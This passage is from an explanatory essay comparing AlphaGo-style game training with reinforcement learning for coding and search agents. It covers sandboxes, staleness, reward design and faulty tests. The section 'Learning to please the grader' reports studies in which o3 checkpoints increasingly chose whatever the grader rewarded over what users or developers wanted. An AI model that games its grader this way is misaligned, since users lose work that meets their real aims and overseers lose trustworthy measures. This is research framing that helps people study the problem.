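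So Beam used about 4.5 GPUs for generation per training GPU, a much lower ratio than AlphaZero's 78 to 1. The chips aren't comparable, but a lower ratio makes sense because a language model without a search tree runs its network about once per token, instead of 800 times per move.

Moving the weights is a much larger task than it was for a game-playing network. The GPUs that generate text copy Beam's new weights directly from the memory of the training GPUs, without waiting for a saved file, and check them before use. Different GPUs can therefore be running different versions at once. If new weights arrive while Beam is generating text, the system keeps the old KV cache until the agent's next turn, then recomputes it. This avoids the interruption that occurs in AReaL, but until then the model combines new weights with a cache computed from old ones. The system records which version generated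 each token so that engineers can trace problems in training.

Beam also sends each token through a few of its 256 *experts*, smaller networks inside the model. A slight numerical difference between the two engines could send a token to a different expert, so training reuses the selections recorded during generation.

Reflection measured the sources of staleness and found that the largest was the difference in age between attempts in the same group. Training that compares several attempts at one task has to wait for all of them, so the quick attempts become stale while the slow ones finish.

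### A computer for every attempt

An AlphaZero actor can copy a chess position almost instantly, but a coding agent needs a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with the right files and software. *Sandman* (2026) describes how a typical software task uses one. The system creates a sandbox from a stored image that contains the project at a particular version. The agent reads the bug report, runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the system extracts its changes as a patch and applies the patch in a second, clean sandbox, where the tests determine the reward. Then the system releases both sandboxes.

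Because the tests run in a second sandbox, anything the agent did to its own environment outside the patch, such as installing a program or leaving a process running, can't affect them. The tests may still accept a wrong patch, though.

In asynchronous training, other attempts can continue while one waits for its sandbox. But the waiting attempt still takes up one of a limited number of places, so slow sandboxes mean fewer finished attempts. Demand is also uneven. A single training job at DeepSeek may request up to about 32,000 sandboxes at once, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026). *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports creating more than 100,000 sandboxes over training and evaluation, and describes a system that adds and removes them automatically as demand changes. The system also restricts network access and keeps passwords and other credentials separate, so that a fault in one sandbox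 doesn't spread to the host machine or to other attempts.

Small delays add up because an agent uses its sandbox dozens of times. In *Orchard* (2026), an open-source system for training agents, a command takes 0.28 seconds on average, so 50 commands add 14 seconds to an attempt, compared with 100 seconds if each command took two. Orchard also sets time limits for creating the sandbox, running each command, calculating the reward and shutting down. If one sandbox fails, training continues without that attempt.

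In some of Beam's tasks, a separate language model judges attempts that passed the tests and can overrule the result. The judge's weights stay fixed during training. If it doesn't respond after several tries, the system can count the attempt as a failure. The agent may then lose credit for a correct solution because of a technical fault, but it won't be rewarded for a pass that wasn't reviewed.

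## What agents inherited, and what games had that agents lack

Ioannis Antonoglou, a founding engineer at DeepMind who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, later co-founded Reflection, the company behind Beam. Yet Beam acts without a search tree and wasn't trained to imitate the results of a search, so it lacks what made AlphaGo Zero distinctive. Whether agents descend from AlphaGo therefore depends on whether descent is traced through the people who built them, the earlier work they cite, or the methods they use.

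### The claims

Hassabis claims the broadest influence for AlphaGo itself. He counts both AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve as applications of its approach, the latter because it explores possible programs much as AlphaGo explored possible moves. He also says that Google's newest Gemini models rely partly on methods from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he doesn't specify which methods.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more generally in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods that make good use of growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge. Chess and Go are among his examples, and he names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. His argument is about which methods work, and it gives little evidence of whether a system's methods came from AlphaGo. Nearly every system in the earlier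 sections uses search, learning or both, including ones whose developers took nothing from AlphaGo.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating human data limits how far AI can advance. They want agents to learn over long periods from their own actions, with rewards from the environment instead of from a person's opinion of an answer. They give AlphaProof as an early example. Sutton has since co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. AlphaGo doesn't fit this ideal well, since it learned largely from simulated games and its weights stayed fixed while it played Lee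 Sedol.

Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, takes a narrower view of which systems descend from AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), she accepts AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof as specialised versions of AlphaGo's recipe, and notes that MuZero's approach improved video compression at YouTube by about 4%. But she doubts that AlphaFold, AlphaCode or AlphaEvolve inherit any concepts from AlphaGo, despite their names.

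Dean and Hassabis thus disagree about AlphaEvolve. Dean's narrower use of the word seems more helpful, because it picks out something that AlphaGo and its successors added. AlphaEvolve does search a huge space for solutions that score well, as Hassabis says, but so do the random walks through flip graphs, and evolutionary programs did it decades before AlphaGo. AlphaEvolve has no value function, and its language model learns nothing from the search.

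### Where the people went

Julian Schrittwieser is an author of the AlphaGo paper and first author of the MuZero paper, and Thomas Hubert worked on AlphaZero and MuZero. Both are also authors of the AlphaCode, AlphaTensor and AlphaProof papers. AlphaCode is therefore as closely connected to AlphaGo by authorship as AlphaTensor is, although it doesn't use AlphaZero's search and AlphaTensor does. Alexander Novikov, Matej Balog, Francisco Ruiz and Pushmeet Kohli worked on AlphaTensor, then on FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. They knew how to train a network by tree search but chose a different method once a language model could propose whole programs.

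Others took their experience to competing companies. Ilya Sutskever, who also co-authored the AlphaGo paper, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist for years, and Schrittwieser moved to Anthropic. Poker also links games to reasoning models, independently of AlphaGo. Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that rely heavily on search, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1.

These careers make it likely that ideas from game playing reached the people who built reasoning models, but we can't tell from them which ideas those people used. Members of the AlphaGo team now disagree about what was most important. Antonoglou's company trains language-model agents, while Thore Graepel, who also worked on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to start a company because he thinks language models lack AlphaGo's most important ability.

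### What the papers credit

Recent papers on agents mostly cite other work on language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) credits o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with showing that large-scale reinforcement learning improves reasoning, and traces the training algorithm to PPO. It doesn't mention AlphaGo, even though Aske Plaat wrote a textbook on reinforcement learning in games. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek do cite AlphaGo and AlphaZero, as the inspiration for the tree search they tried and gave up.

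In *From AlphaGo to AGI*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Antonoglou points out that OpenAI developed PPO on Atari games and simulated robots, and later used it to train ChatGPT. DeepSeek's GRPO is a variant of PPO. Research on games has therefore influenced the training of today's agents a good deal, but much of that influence did not come through AlphaGo.

Citations are an imperfect record of influence because researchers tend to cite the nearest earlier work and leave out ideas that have become common knowledge. AlphaGo's self-play network, for example, learned by a policy gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Researchers who later used policy gradients could have taken them from AlphaGo, Williams or a textbook.

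### What the methods have in common

The table compares AlphaZero with a language-model agent of the kind whose training developers have described in detail.

| Part | AlphaZero | Language-model agent | Source of the agent's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | random weights | a model trained to predict human text | language modelling |
| What training imitates or reinforces | the search's choice at every move | whole attempts that earned a reward | policy gradients |
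| Estimate of how well things will go | a value function | often the average of a group of attempts | GRPO |
| Search before acting | a tree | written reasoning, sometimes parallel attempts | mostly language-model research |
| Arrangement of machines | actors and learners | actors and learners | distributed reinforcement learning, much of it on games |

The last row shows the clearest overlap, since AReaL cites IMPALA and SEED RL directly. The first row shows the biggest difference. AlphaGo Zero showed that a Go program doesn't need human games. An agent, however, learns to read bug reports and write plausible commands from human text, and reinforcement learning has little to reinforce until the model can do these things.

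The difference in the second row grows with the length of the task. An agent's attempt can run to more than 100,000 tokens, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* notes, with a single reward at the end for all of them.

### Graepel's objection

In an article for *MIT Technology Review*, Graepel argued that language models don't reason at all. 机器之心's Chinese-language article *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) describes the argument and the dispute that followed. Graepel starts from move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which commentators at first took for a mistake. The imitation network estimated the chance that a strong human would play it at about 1 in 10,000. The policy would never have picked the move by itself, so Graepel credits the search, which played out the consequences and overrode the policy's preference.

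In his view, a language model has only the intuition. Its written reasoning comes from the same next-token prediction as its answers, and no separate mechanism can overrule those answers. The model also keeps no explicit record of the hypotheses it is considering or its confidence in each. Its knowledge and reasoning are mixed together in the same weights, and its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. AlphaGo's search tree, by contrast, records every continuation it has examined, along with the estimates for each.

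David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, replied that people have the same three failings, and asked whether he himself counts as able to reason. Graepel answered that people reason much better with pen and paper, and better still when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud then suggested that a language model with similar tools would meet Graepel's definition.

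Some agents already have tools of this kind. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem kept a graph of what they had proved and what remained, and Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-3 record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Graepel wants a stricter system in which an independent judge scores each step by how much uncertainty it removes and allows a belief to change only if the evidence supports it.

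The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that language models can reach difficult conclusions without AlphaGo's kind of search. Graepel's concern about checking how they reach those conclusions holds up better. It matters little for a theorem, because Lean can check the proof regardless of how the model produced it. A medical diagnosis has no such check, so a doctor would want to know whether the system relied on bad evidence or made a faulty inference.

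### What a game supplies

The rules of a game determine the score automatically and without error. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right. When both sides use the same network, each wins about half the games that aren't drawn, so there are both successes and failures to compare. An agent's developers have to find tasks at the right level, and harder ones as the agent improves.

Games also produce experience quickly. AlphaZero finished 44 million games of chess in nine hours. At Beam's rate of about 40 rollouts per second, the same number of rollouts would take nearly 13 days. A software task involves far more work than a chess game, so this compares the speed of gathering experience, not the efficiency of the hardware. A new game needs no setup, whereas a coding agent needs a fresh sandbox, and some of its actions outside the sandbox can't be undone.

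The rules of Go are the same in training and in a match, and both players see the whole board. 机器之心 reports that Graepel considers open-ended reasoning harder partly because a system in the real world knows only part of the situation and its actions can have random or unknown effects. A website's layout can change after training, or a colleague can edit a file while the agent is working on it.

These advantages also make mistakes easier to repair. In the fourth game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo misjudged Lee Sedol's move 78 and lost. Antonoglou recalls that the team then collected a benchmark of such blind spots and tried several remedies. Improving the network and training it on more self-play worked best. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows that this approach can still miss errors, but every additional game was scored correctly. When an agent trains against a faulty test, the test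 scores additional attempts with the same error.

### Tests that reject correct work

The faulty tests in AlphaCode's training data mostly accepted wrong programs, but tests can also reject correct ones. Developers long compared coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people had screened for quality. A proposed fix passes if it satisfies tests that the agent can't see. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

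Suppose a user reports that a list of dates appears in the wrong order. The project's original developer fixed this with a new function called `sort_dates`, and the tests call that function by name. An agent that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails the tests, even though the required name wasn't in the report.

Such a test understates an agent's ability in a benchmark and does more damage in training. If six of eight attempts fix the bug and only one of those six guesses the expected name, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Training then makes the other five correct fixes less likely, along with the two wrong ones, and reinforces whatever helped the model guess the name.

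### Learning to please the grader

In Go, satisfying whatever determines the winner is the same as winning. An agent's grader can reward something different from what its users want, and a model may learn to follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

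All the versions came from the same run, so the change most likely came from the training. But this was only one run, and the researchers had to supply the belief about what the grader wanted. The size of the effect may therefore be quite different in a released model that has had safety training and has to infer what its grader wants.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

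Suppose that training consists of 1,000 updates and that two habits both raise the reward. One is a trick that works only in a particular programming environment, and the other is working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. If all the training takes place in that environment, each habit can gain from all 1,000 updates. If developers divide the training equally among ten environments, the trick can gain from only 100 updates, while the second habit can still gain from all 1,000. Developers add variety to build general skills, which benefit in the same way as the second habit, so variety alone can't separate a model that is good at many tasks from one that is good at producing what many graders reward. AlphaZero's training didn't have this problem because each network learned a single game.

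### An exact reward that teaches too little

Jayadas and colleagues found that an exact reward isn't necessarily the best for training, using a model with only 0.8 billion weights. The model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times, because one search had to supply the name needed for the next. The researchers tried three rewards. The strictest gave 1 point if the answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Another gave partial credit for words shared with the reference. The last did the same but gave at least 0.1 for any attempt in the correct format.

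Suppose the reference answer is "Royal Swedish Academy". The answer "Swedish Academy" scores 0 under exact match and 0.8 for shared words. But "Royal Danish Academy", which is wrong, scores 0.67 for shared words. Partial credit for shared words is therefore a less accurate reward, but it can distinguish two answers that both fail the exact match.

The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions, over three runs for each reward. Without training, the model answered 9.2% correctly.

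| Reward | Within 180 training steps | Each run at its full length | Attempts that never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1% | 29.4% | 22.8% |
| Shared words | 30.5% | 31.8% | 12.7% |
| Shared words, with credit for format | 30.7% | 31.5% | 5.0% |

The exact-match reward did worst even though the table measures exact matches. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the attempts GRPO compared too rarely differed in reward. Early in training, about 4.5% of attempts were exactly right, so with five attempts per question, at least 79% of groups would contain no exact match. The model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same reward, whereas partial credit usually gives them different rewards.

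The last column covers only questions that need several facts, and it suggests how the models' behaviour differed. The exact-match reward scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, so it does less to encourage the model to finish. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the model trained on exact matches was right slightly more often than the others.

With only three runs per reward, the ranking could be partly luck. The exact-match reward came last in all three runs after 180 steps, but in only two after the full runs. An earlier study of larger models found the opposite, because models rewarded for shared words sometimes stopped giving final answers. Neither reward is reliably better, so developers of agents have to test which one to use, a choice AlphaZero's developers never faced.

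A higher training reward can't settle it either. In one set of runs, the reward that included credit for format reached the highest score during training, 0.358 against 0.314 for shared words alone. It also had the lowest peak rate of exact matches, because wrong answers could earn credit for being well formed.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, though they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. The way developers train agents gives some reason to expect this gap. A model can learn from millions of attempts when a program can check the results, but nobody can check millions of business strategies.

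The sociologist of science Harry Collins thinks the gap is permanent for science. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that computers can make discoveries, even ones beyond human ability, in a closed space such as a game with fixed rules or a clean dataset. Frontier science also requires deciding what counts as data and inventing language for unforeseen problems, which he thinks only members of a scientific community can do. He counts mathematics as a closed space, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute him. But he gives no clear reason why an agent that works with scientists every day, reading their messages and running their experiments, could never participate enough in that community to do the same.

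Others expect learned graders to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines measurements from the environment into a reward. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and step count. Developers would correct the network when users were dissatisfied. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score answers against a checklist written for each question. On a medical benchmark, training on these scores worked better than training on a single overall rating. A commenter in the dispute over Graepel's article took a similar position. They conceded that language models aren't yet reliable where nobody can verify the answer, but blamed current reinforcement learning rather than the models' design.

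The case for learned graders is strongest where judging is easier than doing. A model that can't write a good legal argument may still detect that one ignores the main precedent, and graders should improve as models do. But training also rewards answers that the grader wrongly scores highly. For this reason, DeepSeek used its learned reward models for only the last 400 steps of R1's training. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that more training can make a model attend more closely to what its grader rewards. A grader therefore has to be accurate on the unusual answers a model learns to produce for a high score, which is much harder than agreeing with people on ordinary ones.

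Researchers could check whether the approach is working by comparing a learned grader's scores with those of people who had no part in training it. If both rise together over a long training run, the gap is closing. If only the grader's scores rise, the model is learning the grader's mistakes. Even a good result would be consistent with much of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's position, because they expect the pace of change in society to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do.
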